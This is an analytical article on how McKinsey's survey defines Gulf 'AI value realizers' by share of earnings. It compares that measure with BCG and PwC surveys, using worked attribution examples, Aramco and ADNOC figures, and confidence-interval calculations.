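Aramco would probably not be among the 11 percent because McKinsey measures value as a share of earnings, not as an amount of money. To count as a value realizer, an organisation had to meet three conditions:

- it uses AI in at least one business function;
- it is scaling AI or has fully scaled it;
- it can attribute at least 5 percent of its earnings to AI.

The condition about use is almost redundant, since an organisation that is scaling AI must already be using it. The condition about scaling excludes about 69 percent of organisations, regardless of how much they earn from AI. Of the 42 organisations that were scaling AI, meaning they had moved beyond pilots, roughly 15 also passed the earnings test. That is about 35 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of all the organisations surveyed.

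Alatovic and colleagues define the earnings condition as "at least 5 percent" of earnings in their main text, but as "more than 5%" in a note under one of the charts. An organisation at exactly 5 percent would meet only the first definition. Several respondents may have given that figure, because executives who are guessing often choose round numbers. In a survey this small, counting three respondents differently would change the share that qualifies by about 2 percentage points.

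Alatovic and colleagues print the survey questions about use, stage of deployment and risk, but not the one about earnings. Readers therefore cannot tell whether respondents picked from a list of ranges or wrote down a number, which year they were told to consider, or whether they were told to deduct the cost of the AI.

The missing question matters most for companies that sell AI. The chart note describes a value realizer as an organisation that "generates" earnings from AI. A software company in Riyadh that sells chatbots could truthfully attribute nearly all its earnings to AI, even if its own staff get little benefit from it. If the question covered only gains from using AI, the same company might answer 1 percent.

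### The other 89 percent

The other 89 percent failed at least one of the three conditions, but they may still have earned something from AI. Combining the 11 percent with the answers about stages of deployment gives a rough breakdown, because the number of people who answered varied by question.

| Group | Share of respondents | Earnings from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not using AI | 15% | None |
| Experimenting or piloting | 54% | Not published, and could be any amount |
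| Scaling AI, but not value realizers | about 20% | Not published, but below the threshold or unknown |
| Value realizers | 11% | About 5% or more |

Only the 15 percent of organisations that do not use AI are certain to earn nothing from it. The report gives no separate share for organisations whose gains are too small to count as measurable value, and it counts them the same as organisations that have lost money on AI.

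An executive who does not know how much AI contributes cannot attribute 5 percent of earnings to it. The 89 percent of organisations not counted as earning measurable value may therefore include some with large gains that nobody has calculated.

"Measurable value" is a poor label for what the 11 percent have. "A large reported effect on earnings" would be more accurate, because organisations can measure many other results. Alatovic and colleagues themselves recommend tracking "cost savings, revenue uplift, or cycle-time reduction". If a bank uses AI to cut its mortgage approval time from ten days to two, it has a measurable result even before anyone works out the effect on profit.

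### How a company attributes earnings to AI

Attribution means deciding how much of a change in profit AI caused. A hypothetical Saudi oil company shows how much the answer depends on the method. It earns 1 billion riyals a year and has installed an AI system that predicts when pumps will fail, so engineers can fix them first.

The company needs a baseline, a measurement from before it introduced AI. Repairs at the sites that now have the system cost 400 million riyals in the year before and 320 million in the year after, a fall of 80 million. If the company had recorded only its total repair costs, it could not have calculated even this fall.

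Part of the fall may have come from a cheaper contract for spare parts that the company signed in the same year. The company can estimate the contract's effect by using similar sites without the AI system as a comparison group. Repair costs at those sites fell by 5 percent, and 5 percent of 400 million is 20 million. That leaves 60 million as the saving from AI.

The comparison works only if the two groups of sites are similar. If managers first installed the system at sites where pumps had just had an unusually bad year, repair costs there would probably have returned to normal anyway, and the company would credit AI with the drop.

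The system costs 20 million riyals a year to run, including computing, licences and the people who maintain it, so the net saving is 40 million a year. The company also paid 60 million to build it. Spreading that over three years adds another 20 million a year in costs, which reduces the annual net saving to 20 million.

Time saved is the hardest item to handle. An AI assistant saves 500 of the company's engineers four hours each a week on writing reports. Over 48 working weeks this comes to 96,000 hours, worth 14.4 million riyals at 150 riyals an hour. But the company still pays the same salaries, so its earnings have not changed. Earnings will rise only if the company cuts overtime, hires fewer engineers than it otherwise would, or gives the engineers other work that brings in money.

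The table shows what the company could report, in millions of riyals.

| What the company counts | Gain from AI | Earnings | Share | Passes at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole fall in repair costs | 80 | 1,000 | 8% | Yes |
| The saving after comparison with other sites | 60 | 1,000 | 6% | Yes |
| That saving, less running costs | 40 | 1,000 | 4% | No |
| That saving, less running and building costs | 20 | 1,000 | 2% | No |
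| The saving less running costs, plus the engineers' time | 54.4 | 1,000 | 5.4% | Yes |
| The saving less running costs, after oil prices fall | 40 | 500 | 8% | Yes |

The top five rows describe the same company in the same year. The company counts as a value realizer if its director reports gross savings of 6 percent, but not if the director deducts running costs and reports 4 percent. The definition can therefore penalise careful accounting. Most respondents probably did no such calculation when filling in the online questionnaire, and the published method did not require one.

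### When earnings change

In the last row, a fall in oil prices has halved the company's earnings to 500 million riyals. The pumps still need the same repairs, so the net saving is still 40 million, but that is now 8 percent of earnings. The company now counts as a value realizer even though its AI has not improved. If earnings had doubled instead, the same saving would have been 2 percent. The value of a gain from pumping more oil, by contrast, would fall with the oil price.

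Gulf companies' earnings can change enough to affect whether a gain from AI passes the test. Aramco made a profit of $121 billion in 2023, according to ABC News' *Low energy prices sting Aramco profits and squeeze Saudi development plans*. By 2025, its net income had dropped to $93 billion, as oil prices fell and the company wrote down the value of some chemicals businesses. A fixed gain worth 4 percent of the 2023 profit would have been worth 5.2 percent of the 2025 profit. Aramco's average crude price fell by about 14 percent in the year McKinsey ran its survey, so the test was probably a little easier for oil companies than it would have been a year earlier.

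The choice of earnings measure can matter even more than the year. Aramco reports that its downstream segment, which includes refining and chemicals, had an EBIT of minus $2.5 billion in 2025. Adjusted EBIT, which excludes write-downs and other unusual items, was $10 billion. If the segment were a separate company, the 5 percent threshold could not sensibly be applied to its loss. On the adjusted figure, it would need about $500 million in AI gains to meet the threshold. In 2024, when adjusted EBIT was $2.4 billion, it would have needed about $120 million.

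### Aramco and ADNOC

The threshold is much easier to reach for a company with a thin profit margin. A supermarket chain with sales of 1,000 million riyals and costs of 950 million earns 50 million, so it needs a gain of 2.5 million, which it could get by cutting costs by about 0.3 percent. For Aramco, 5 percent of adjusted EBIT in 2025 was $9.9 billion. To save that much, it would have had to cut its $257 billion operating costs by almost 4 percent.

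Measuring AI's value as a share of earnings makes sense if the aim is to find out how much AI matters to a company's profit, because a 5 percent rise in earnings is the same relative gain for the owners of any company. But the share is weak evidence of which company is better at using AI, and reporters often present the 11 percent as if it measured that skill.

Aramco calculates its $2.6 billion AI gain using a metric it calls Technology Realized Value, which it says a third party verifies. The metric measures the extra financial benefit of Aramco's own technologies compared with a business baseline. Other technologies contributed $2.7 billion in 2025, for a total of $5.3 billion. Against unadjusted EBIT of $187 billion, the AI gain is 1.4 percent instead of 1.3, and it would have to almost quadruple to reach 5 percent.

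Even 1.3 percent may be too high as a share of one year's earnings, because the metric includes avoided capital spending. Companies spread the cost of long-lived assets such as oil wells over many years. If AI makes a new well $20 million cheaper and Aramco spreads the well's cost over 20 years, EBIT rises by about $1 million a year, not by $20 million at once. The published definition also doesn't mention deducting the cost of the technology, and Aramco increased its AI computing capacity tenfold in 2025.

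However, the metric covers only technologies that Aramco developed itself, so it excludes any gains from bought-in tools such as an office chatbot. Those gains would need to be worth over $7 billion a year for Aramco to pass, which seems very unlikely.

ADNOC's published figure is older and smaller. ADNOC (2024) announced that more than 30 AI tools had generated $500 million in value in 2023 and avoided up to 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2022 and 2023. Avoided emissions are another result that a company can measure but that may never appear in its earnings.

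Calculating the exact share would require the whole ADNOC group's 2023 earnings, but later figures for part of the group suggest that the share was small. The group's six listed companies earned a combined $16.7 billion in 2025 before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), according to The National's *Adnoc's listed companies post combined $9.7bn in net profit* (2026). The $500 million is 3 percent of that. It would be a somewhat larger share of EBIT, which is lower than EBITDA because it deducts the falling value of equipment and other assets.

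But the listed companies are only part of the group. For $500 million to be at least 5 percent of the whole group's earnings, the group could have earned no more than $10 billion. The National reports that the listed companies alone made a net profit of $9.7 billion in 2025. Their EBIT was almost certainly higher, because net profit is calculated after interest and tax.

ADNOC would therefore probably have failed the earnings test in 2023. Its position at the time of the survey is less clear, because it had introduced many more AI tools by then and its gains may have grown substantially. In its review of 2025, ADNOC highlights 200 AI use cases and 40,000 colleagues "equipped with AI skills", but neither number can be converted into a share of earnings.

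### Organisations without earnings

A ministry has no earnings, so it cannot attribute 5 percent of them to AI. McKinsey's survey included the public and social sectors, but Alatovic and colleagues do not explain how they treated organisations without earnings. If a ministry left the earnings question blank, they could have excluded it from the calculation or counted it as missing the 5 percent threshold.

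A ministry might use AI to cut the time it takes to issue a business licence from 15 days to three. Companies could then open 12 days sooner, which may be worth far more to the economy than the system costs. The ministry itself might save nothing, or it might save 10 million riyals out of a budget of 500 million. That would be 2 percent of its spending, which is not comparable with a share of profit.

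Charities, like many public hospitals and universities, have the same problem. If a charity uses AI to answer twice as many calls with the same staff, it has doubled its output without earning anything. A respondent could count the charity's surplus as earnings, but a charity that spends everything it raises has no surplus.

The effect on the 11 percent figure is probably small. Sixteen of the organisations that use AI were in the sector covering social services, healthcare and education, and some of these, such as pharmaceutical companies, do have earnings. Removing all 16 from the full sample of 139 would raise the figure only to about 12 percent. The problem is much more serious for judging how well Gulf governments use AI, because they cannot meet the measure however well they use it.

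### Losses that never happen

Banks have earnings, but much of what AI does for them is prevent losses. Suppose a bank loses 100 million riyals to fraud in one year and then installs a new AI system. The next year, criminals double their attempts, the system blocks half of them, and the bank loses 100 million riyals again. Its accounts show no improvement, although it would have lost 200 million without the system.

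The bank could measure the saving with a comparison group, but this would be expensive because it would have to switch the system off for some customers and let the fraud through. A safer method is to run the old and new systems on the same past transactions and compare how much fraud each catches. This gives a reasonable estimate, although criminals may change their methods once the new system is live.

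The value of older systems is easy to overlook. The savings from a bank's ten-year-old fraud model are already part of normal earnings, and the baseline is long out of date. The director may not think to attribute any profit to the model, even if switching it off would cost the bank 10 percent of its earnings.

The value of AI is even harder to measure in lending. When a model rejects a loan application, the bank never finds out whether that customer would have repaid. If the model approves better loans this year, the benefit may appear only two or three years later, when fewer borrowers default. So a bank could have a very good lending model at the time of the survey and still have no gain to report.

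Industrial companies also use AI to avoid losses. Sultan Al Jaber, ADNOC's chief executive, said its AI was helping to cut unplanned shutdowns by half, according to Bloomberg. ADNOC can check the reduction by comparing the number of shutdowns with past years. To put a value on it, the company also has to estimate how long the avoided shutdowns would have lasted and how much output it would have lost. It must then decide how much of the reduction came from AI and how much from better maintenance.

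### BCG's AI Leaders

Two months after McKinsey's report, BCG's *Unlocking Potential* (Mourtada, Littig and colleagues, 2026) gave a much higher figure, classing 39 percent of Gulf organisations as AI Leaders. It covered 196 organisations in seven industries across Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

BCG scored each organisation on 41 capabilities, such as setting an AI strategy, managing data and training staff, and used the scores to place it at one of four levels: Stagnating, Emerging, Scaling or Future-built. BCG calls organisations at the top two levels AI Leaders and the rest AI Laggards. The Emerging level runs from 25 to 49 points, so an organisation appears to need at least 50 to be a Leader. Mourtada and colleagues do not explain in the text how much each capability counts towards the score.

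| | McKinsey's value realizers | BCG's AI Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 11% | 39% |
| Sample | 139 executives and directors | 196 organisations |
| Countries | All six Gulf states | Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates |
| Main test | Share of earnings attributed to AI | Score on 41 digital and AI capabilities |
| Minimum financial gain | About 5% of earnings | None stated |

An organisation can easily pass one test and fail the other. A bank with a good data platform, a chief AI officer and a large training programme might score 60 points and be a Leader, even though AI adds only 2 percent to its earnings. A chain of electronics shops might add 8 percent to its earnings by using one AI system to set prices in every branch. It would be a value realizer, but it might score 30 points and be a Laggard because it has no data strategy and little training.

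BCG's score also covers digital maturity in general, so an organisation can gain points for capabilities that have little to do with AI. Mourtada and colleagues found that Gulf organisations score only 2 percentage points lower on core AI capabilities than on digital maturity as a whole. This gap probably explains little of the difference between 39 and 11 percent.

Public bodies benefit most from the change of definition. A ministry can have a strategy, good data and trained staff, and BCG ranked the Gulf's public sector second among the seven industries. Energy companies did badly, with only 25 percent classed as Leaders. BCG's test does not depend on profit, so their large profits cannot be the only reason they might look weak in a study of AI.

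BCG classed 39 percent of Gulf organisations as AI Leaders based on their capability, not their financial results. It then compared them with Laggards and found that revenue growth was 2.2 percentage points higher among Leaders and cost reduction was 2.6 points higher. Mourtada and colleagues describe Leaders as "consistently unlocking measurable business impact", but the 39 percent is a measure of capability, so it does not directly conflict with the finding that 11 percent earn measurable value.

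If AI caused these differences, many Leaders would pass McKinsey's earnings test. For example, a company with revenue of 1,000 million riyals and costs of 800 million earns 200 million. Cutting its costs by 2.6 percent would save about 21 million, or a tenth of its earnings. But the comparison cannot show that AI was the cause, because a fast-growing company already has more money to spend on data, staff and AI. BCG describes a "virtuous cycle" in which Leaders reinvest in AI, so money and capability may each increase the other.

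BCG also estimates that AI agents produce 17 percent of the value that Gulf organisations get from AI, and it expects this share to reach 29 percent by 2028. Both figures are shares of the gain from AI, so if AI produced 2 percent of a company's earnings and agents produced 17 percent of that, agents would account for about 0.3 percent of its earnings. The estimate is less reliable than McKinsey's, because respondents would need to know the total value of their AI before they could split it by type of AI.

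A fairer comparison for BCG's 39 percent is the 31 percent of McKinsey's respondents whose organisations were scaling AI. Both figures measure organisations' progress with AI without requiring a particular level of profit. With samples of this size, the 8-point gap could be due to chance even if both surveys had selected organisations at random. McKinsey's earnings test accounts for the remaining drop from 31 to 11 percent.

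## Whether Gulf firms do worse than firms elsewhere

Many readers take the headline to mean that Gulf firms adopt AI readily but are unusually bad at profiting from it. For that to be true, three things would have to hold:

- Gulf organisations use AI at least as much as organisations elsewhere;
- few Gulf organisations earn much from it;
- a larger share of organisations elsewhere do.

The headline gives no figures from outside the Gulf, so it cannot show that Gulf firms are unusual, and Alatovic and colleagues do not argue that they are. They compare only one of their results with a worldwide figure, the share of organisations that use AI.

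### Margins of error

Even a perfectly random sample of this size would give only a rough estimate. How rough depends on the number of answers used to calculate the 11 percent, which Alatovic and colleagues do not publish. It is probably close to 118, because 13 respondents from value realizers and 104 or 105 others answered the question about capabilities, and 13 out of 118 is 11 percent. However, Alatovic and colleagues may have calculated the share from a different number of answers.

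The standard error measures how far a sample's result typically falls from the true share. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of answers. For the value realizers, √(0.11 × 0.89/118) is about 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. About 95 percent of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, here 5.6 points. The range around 11 percent is therefore about 5 to 17 percent.

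This simple method works poorly for small shares in small samples because the standard error depends on the true share, which is unknown. The Wilson interval, a better method, includes every true share that would make the observed result unsurprising. If the true share were 6 percent, about 95 percent of samples would give a result between 2 and 10 percent. A result of 11 percent would be surprising, so the interval excludes 6 percent. If the true share were 7 percent, results of up to 11.6 percent would be unsurprising, so the interval includes 7 percent. The upper limit is about 18 percent.

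| Step | Value realizers | Users of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 13 of about 118 | 110 of 131 |
| Share | 11% | 84% |
| Standard error | 2.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 1.96 standard errors | 5.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Simple 95% interval | 5% to 17% | 78% to 90% |
| Wilson 95% interval | 7% to 18% | 77% to 89% |

If the base was all 139 respondents, the Wilson interval would be 7 to 17 percent for the true share of value realizers, so it hardly matters which base was used. The finding that most organisations in the group use AI is much more secure, because it holds across the whole interval around 84 percent.

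### What the intervals leave out

These intervals account only for chance variation in a random sample, not for any error from how McKinsey chose whom to invite, who replied, or how well directors judged their own firms.

Suppose McKinsey invited 2,000 executives, of whom 100 worked for value realizers, so the true share was 5 percent. If 12 percent of those 100 replied but only 6 percent of the other 1,900 did, McKinsey would receive 12 replies from value realizers and 114 from the rest. It would report a share of 9.5 percent, almost double the true share, and the Wilson interval would start above 5 percent. Inviting ten times as many people at the same reply rates would still give 9.5 percent, with a narrower interval.

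The bias could also be downward, if executives at the most successful companies were too busy to reply or preferred not to discuss their results. But enthusiasts seem more likely to have replied.

The choice of whom to invite can bias a survey's result. If McKinsey invited mostly people in Dubai and Riyadh, the 11 percent would largely describe those two cities. The intervals are also calculated as if each answer were independent, so two directors reporting on the same company would make the sample look larger than it is.

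Errors of judgement are a particular problem when the group being counted is small. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 organisations, 60 meet the earnings threshold and 940 do not. If a fifth of the 60 underestimate their gains, the survey counts 48 of them. If only one in 15 of the 940 overestimates, that adds about 63. The survey would then find about 111 value realizers, or 11 percent, when the true figure was 6 percent. Overestimates have the larger effect because far more organisations can make them.

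None of this is unique to the Gulf. McKinsey runs a worldwide survey with similar questions, and comparing the Gulf survey with it can still be useful if both have the same biases to the same degree.

### McKinsey's worldwide surveys

*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the worldwide survey closest in time to the Gulf one. Tinkoff and colleagues report the next edition, which McKinsey ran about nine months after the Gulf survey.

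| | Gulf, 2025 | World, 2025 | World, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | August to September | 25 June to 29 July | 4 May to 8 June |
| Respondents | 139 | 1,993 | 1,719 |
| Countries | 6 | 105 | 97 |
| Rank of respondents | Senior executives and directors | All levels | All levels |
| From organisations with over $1 billion in revenue | Not published | 38% | 36% |
| Weighting | None mentioned | By national GDP | By national GDP |

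McKinsey weights each answer by the share of world GDP that the respondent's country produces, to adjust for differences in response rates. If 50 Americans and 50 Omanis answered, the Americans would determine almost the whole result. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, and the six Gulf states combined produce about 2 percent. The global results in these surveys therefore mainly reflect the United States, China and Europe, and do not show how the Gulf compares with, say, Turkey or Malaysia.

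The worldwide samples are large enough to have narrow margins of error, but McKinsey doesn't explain in either report how it recruited the respondents. The Gulf sample has the same weakness, and nobody outside McKinsey can tell whether the worldwide samples have it to the same degree.

### Use and scaling

In 2025, 88 percent of respondents worldwide said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, compared with 84 percent in the Gulf. With samples of these sizes, a gap of up to about 6 points could be due to chance.

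The questions also differed slightly. The worldwide list had 11 functions, including knowledge management, such as finding information in a company's own documents, which the Gulf list left out. Singla and colleagues found that knowledge management was one of the most common uses of AI. A Gulf respondent whose company used AI only for this had to think to write it in under "other". The mix of industries could also matter, since the worldwide rate ranged from 83 to 96 percent across industries.

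In 2023, the Gulf was ahead in AI use, with 62 percent against 55 percent worldwide, but that gap could also have been chance. On this evidence, Gulf organisations use AI about as much as organisations elsewhere. The figures for AI agents are close too. Sixty percent of Gulf respondents said their organisations used agents to some extent, while 62 percent worldwide said theirs were at least experimenting with them.

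Among organisations that use AI, about 36 percent in the Gulf are at the scaling stage, compared with 38 percent worldwide in 2025. The 31 percent reported for the Gulf is lower because it is a share of all organisations, including the 15 percent that don't use AI. The table gives every stage as a share of the organisations that use AI.

| Stage, as a share of organisations using AI | Gulf, 2025 | World, 2025 |
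|---|---|---|
| Experimenting | 32% | 32% |
| Piloting | 32% | 30% |
| Scaling or fully scaled | 36% | 38% |

The two columns are almost identical. But the 95 percent interval for the Gulf's 36 percent runs from about 28 to 46 percent, so the true figures could easily differ by several points in either direction.

Singla and colleagues split the worldwide 38 percent into two groups: 31 percent of organisations using AI were scaling it, and 7 percent had fully scaled it. Alatovic and colleagues do not give this split for the Gulf. If it were the same there, about 6 percent of all Gulf organisations would have fully scaled AI.

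Company size is the main reason to doubt that Gulf firms are level with firms elsewhere, because large organisations are further along everywhere. In the worldwide survey of 2025, nearly half of respondents from companies with over $5 billion in revenue said they had reached the scaling stage, compared with 29 percent from companies with under $100 million. These are shares of all respondents, so they can be compared directly with the Gulf's 31 percent, which is close to the result for the smallest companies. In 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 54 percent of organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI, compared with a third of smaller ones.

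Alatovic and colleagues do not publish the revenue of the organisations in their sample, so we cannot tell how those organisations compare with similar ones elsewhere. They would be well behind if most respondents worked for billion-dollar groups, but level or slightly ahead if most worked for mid-sized family companies. BCG classes 39 percent of organisations in the Gulf as AI Leaders, compared with 40 percent worldwide, so its measure of capability shows no lag.

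### Large effects on earnings

In 2025, 11 percent of Gulf organisations were value realizers, while about 6 percent of respondents worldwide were what McKinsey calls AI high performers. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Gulf organisations are almost twice as likely to earn a lot from AI, the opposite of what readers take from the headline. The interval for the Gulf figure starts just above 6 percent, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference very well, and the differing definitions explain it better.

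| | Value realizer, Gulf | AI high performer, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings condition | About 5% or more of earnings | About 5% or more of EBIT |
| Second condition | The organisation is scaling AI | The respondent calls AI's value "significant" |
| Share in 2025 | 11% | About 6% |

The earnings conditions are nearly the same, and the 2025 worldwide report is as inconsistent as the Gulf one about whether exactly 5 percent counts. The definitions differ mainly in the second condition.

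A company that uses AI in only one department, where it produces 8 percent of EBIT, is a high performer if its director calls this value significant. It might not be a value realizer, though, because it has not scaled AI across the organisation. A company that is scaling AI and attributes 5 percent of earnings to it is a value realizer, but it is not a high performer if its director considers the value decent rather than significant.

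The published results suggest that roughly 4.5 to 19.5 percent of respondents worldwide would meet the Gulf definition. Singla and colleagues found that 39 percent of respondents attributed any EBIT effect to AI, and most of those put it below 5 percent. So fewer than half of the 39 percent, or less than 19.5 percent of all respondents, could have met the earnings condition. The lower limit comes from the high performers, who made up 6 percent of respondents. About three-quarters of them said their organisations were scaling AI, so about 4.5 percent of all respondents would meet both Gulf conditions.

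If McKinsey applied the Gulf definition to its worldwide answers from 2025, the result would therefore be between about 4.5 and 19.5 percent. The Gulf's 11 percent is near the middle of that range, so it could be more than double the worldwide figure or little more than half of it.

The comparison is more uncertain because the Gulf survey had only senior respondents, while the worldwide surveys included all levels. This difference is smaller than it sounds. Of the 1,490 worldwide respondents in 2026 who used AI in their own work and whose rank Tinkoff and colleagues report, 1,078 (72 percent) were top executives or senior managers.

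Senior people seem to have a better experience of AI. In the same survey, 31 percent of executives and senior managers reported at least one negative effect on their own work, such as stress or mental fatigue, compared with 47 percent of middle managers and other employees. These answers don't directly measure profit, but if senior people also give more generous estimates of AI's contribution to earnings, the Gulf figure would be slightly too high for a fair comparison.

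The comparison supports the view that wide use of AI and rare large gains are normal. In 2026, 89 percent of respondents worldwide reported regular use of AI, 37 percent attributed any EBIT to it, and about 6 percent were high performers. The comparison does not support the claim that a larger share of organisations elsewhere earn much from AI, and without that claim the argument about Gulf firms fails. It does not show that Gulf firms do better, either.

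McKinsey could settle much of this without a new survey by publishing the share of respondents in each existing survey who attributed at least 5 percent of earnings to AI, with no second condition, and breaking that share down by company size.

### PwC's survey of chief executives

PwC, an accounting and consulting group, also sells advice on AI, but its survey is separate from McKinsey's. PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories from 30 September to 10 November 2025, including 312 in 11 Middle Eastern territories. Like McKinsey, it weights its worldwide and regional results by GDP.

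In the Middle East edition of PwC's survey (2026), 43 percent of Gulf chief executives said their companies had applied AI to a large or very large extent in sales, marketing and customer service, compared with 39 percent across the Middle East and 22 percent worldwide. More than a third in the Gulf had built AI directly into their products and services, but fewer than one in five had done so worldwide.

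PwC's figures appear to show a much bigger Gulf lead than McKinsey's, which were nearly equal, but PwC also set a higher bar. The construction company whose marketing team uses a chatbot on Mondays counts as using AI in McKinsey's survey, but its chief executive would probably not tell PwC that marketing used AI to a large extent. Gulf companies could be about as likely as others to use AI at all, but more likely to use it heavily. Their chief executives may also describe their companies' AI use more generously.

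If heavy use really is twice as common in the Gulf, a critic could argue that gains should be twice as common too, so average gains would be disappointing. Testing this would require PwC's regional figures on AI's financial effects. Worldwide, PwC found that 30 percent of chief executives reported higher revenue from AI over the previous 12 months and 26 percent reported lower costs, while 56 percent reported neither. Twelve percent reported both, according to PwC's press release of January 2026. The Middle East edition gives no equivalent figures, so the most important regional comparison cannot be made from the survey.

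PwC's Qatar findings (2026) report that nearly three-quarters of chief executives there said AI had increased their revenue, compared with 29 percent worldwide. PwC does not state how many people responded, but most of the percentages in the Qatar edition fit a sample of 31, such as 97 percent (30 of 31), 84 percent (26) and 61 percent (19). If the sample was 31, the 95 percent confidence interval for the revenue result would be roughly 57 to 86 percent, still far above the worldwide figure.

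The Qatari result is hard to believe mainly for reasons other than chance. The edition is careless in places, giving the share of chief executives who plan a major acquisition as 97 percent on one page and 90 percent on another. The respondents were also very optimistic. 97 percent expected the national economy to improve, while 55 percent of chief executives worldwide expected the same of their own economies. High hopes for AI are common across the region. In PwC's survey a year earlier, 70 percent of Gulf chief executives believed that generative AI would increase profitability within 12 months, according to Middle East AI News' *GCC CEOs see AI as key to growth*.

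Rising sales also make it harder to tell how much AI contributes. Companies in the Middle East reported average revenue growth of 12 percent, compared with 8 percent worldwide. A chief executive whose sales are growing quickly anyway may credit AI with some of the growth, and without a baseline nobody can disprove it.

Even if the Qatari answers are accurate, they do not conflict with McKinsey's 11 percent, because PwC asked whether AI had increased revenue, with no minimum. A hotel that gained a few extra bookings from an AI chatbot could say yes even if the gain were a tiny fraction of its earnings.

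High profit margins make McKinsey's threshold harder to reach, and PwC's results suggest that margins are higher in the Gulf than elsewhere. According to PwC's UAE findings, companies in the United Arab Emirates had an average net profit margin of 14 percent, in line with the Middle East as a whole, compared with 10 percent worldwide. Suppose two companies each have sales of 1,000 million dirhams and use AI to cut their costs by 0.6 percent. Before tax and interest, the results would be as follows.

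| | Company with a 10% margin | Company with a 14% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before the saving | 100 million | 140 million |
| Costs | 900 million | 860 million |
| Saving from AI | 5.4 million | 5.2 million |
| Saving as a share of those earnings | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Passes at 5%? | Yes | No |

If Gulf companies in McKinsey's sample had similarly high margins, a lower share of value realizers would not have been evidence of less skill.

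Chief executives' answers about AI also change quickly. In early summer 2026, about eight months after the main survey, PwC asked 351 of the same people around the world five questions. The overall results were similar, but 51 percent had switched between reporting a positive effect, no effect and a negative effect, according to PwC's follow-up of July 2026. Some of their companies had presumably made or lost money on AI in the meantime, while at others only the chief executive's estimate may have changed. If Gulf directors' answers are as changeable, many of McKinsey's 13 or so value realizers might no longer qualify, and other organisations might have replaced them, leaving the figure at 11 percent.

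## Whether missing skills, data and management explain the gap

Alatovic and colleagues explain the small number of value realizers by a lack of capabilities, meaning the staff, systems and working methods that an organisation needs to get results from AI. Their argument has three premises:

- most organisations that are not value realizers already have committed leaders and a funded plan;
- fewer than half of them have the capabilities to carry out the plan;
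- nearly all value realizers have those capabilities.

They conclude that the capabilities turn AI into earnings. Their evidence is one survey question, in which respondents rated how far they agreed with four statements about their organisations.

| Capability | What the statement described | Agreement among other organisations | Value realizers claiming strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic alignment | Senior leaders committed to a clear, well-funded plan | 72% of 104 | Not published |
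| Talent and operating model | A plan for hiring, keeping and training staff, and an organisation that can deliver AI at scale | 43% of 104 | 11 of 13 |
| Change management | A clear strategy for adopting and scaling AI, with leaders promoting it | 41% of 105 | 11 or 12 of 13 |
| Technology and data | Established systems and well-organised data | 37% of 105 | 11 of 13 |

The first premise has two weaknesses. The respondents were senior executives and directors, so when they praised their leaders' commitment they were partly rating themselves. And without the value realizers' answer on strategic alignment, nobody can tell whether their leaders are more committed than those at other organisations.

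The count for change management is also unclear. Alatovic and colleagues write that 11 of the 13 were strong in each of the last three areas, but later that "all but one", or 12, had change management in place. Both statements can be true if 11 respondents claimed all three strengths at once. In that case, 11 of 13 should be compared with the share of other organisations that claimed all three. The report does not give that share, but it can be no higher than 37 percent.

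### Could the difference be chance?

Suppose value realizers were no different from other organisations, so that each had a 40 percent chance of claiming a particular strength. The probability that at least 11 of 13 would claim it is the sum of the probabilities for exactly 11, 12 and 13:

78 × 0.4¹¹ × 0.6² + 13 × 0.4¹² × 0.6 + 0.4¹³ ≈ 0.0013

The 78 and the 13 are the numbers of ways to pick 11 and 12 respondents out of 13. The result is about 1 in 760, but this treats the 40 percent as exact when it comes from only about 105 answers. Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both groups, gives about 1 in 200 for talent, 1 in 320 for change management and 1 in 740 for technology and data, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

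The size of the difference is much less certain. The 95 percent Wilson interval for 11 out of 13 runs from 58 to 96 percent, so the value realizers' lead could be under 20 points or over 50. All three results come from the same few people, so they don't independently confirm one another.

Turning the figures around shows how often organisations that claim a capability are value realizers.

| Capability | Value realizers among organisations that claim it | Value realizers among those that do not |
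|---|---|---|
| Talent and operating model | 11 of 56 (20%) | 2 of 61 (3%) |
| Change management | 11 of 54 (20%) | 2 of 64 (3%) |
| Technology and data | 11 of 50 (22%) | 2 of 68 (3%) |

For each capability, about four in five organisations that claim to have it are still not value realizers, so having it is not enough. The 3 percent figure is better evidence for McKinsey's argument, because it suggests that large gains are rare without these capabilities.

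### Other reasons for the difference

Part of the difference comes from the definitions. An organisation must be scaling AI to be a value realizer, and two of the statements mention scale. The other organisations include all those that do not use AI, probably about 18 of the 105, and these have little reason to have AI staff or an adoption strategy.

A better comparison would be with organisations that are scaling AI but are not value realizers, probably about 24 of the 105. Since 39 of the 105 claimed strong technology and data, all 24 could have been among them. In that case, strong technology and data would distinguish organisations that scale AI from those that don't, but would not explain why some organisations that scale it earn far more from it than others. McKinsey could check this with its survey responses.

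Gains from AI may also fund the capabilities. Suppose a bank buys a fraud system that saves it 50 million riyals a year, then uses some of the money to hire data engineers and tidy its records. By the time of the survey it has large gains and strong capabilities, but the gains came first. McKinsey suggested something similar about its 2024 survey, which found ten value realizers among 140 respondents. These ten organisations managed AI risks more carefully than the others, and McKinsey thought this might be because they had used generative AI more and had run into the risks directly.

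The answers may also reflect the halo effect, the tendency to rate everything about a successful project highly. A director whose AI programme is making money will probably think well of its team and data, while a director with an equally good team and a failed project may judge them more harshly. The same person reported both the earnings and the capabilities, so the survey cannot separate the two judgements.

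Good management or the industry a company works in could produce both the capabilities and the gains. A well-run company may be good at training staff, keeping records and cutting costs, with or without AI. McKinsey noted in 2024 that value realizers were mostly in energy and materials, financial services and advanced manufacturing, where it expected some of the largest gains. Its 2023 report described construction as an industry of subcontractors and small firms, many of which do not collect the data that AI needs and cannot afford the initial costs. A bank might therefore have better data and larger gains than a builder even if their managers were equally good.

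Alatovic and colleagues also cite McKinsey research on financial services, in which 70 percent of organisations with centralised AI teams had put pilots into production, compared with about 30 percent of those with decentralised ones. This comparison has the same problem, because a company may set up a central team after its first few pilots succeed.

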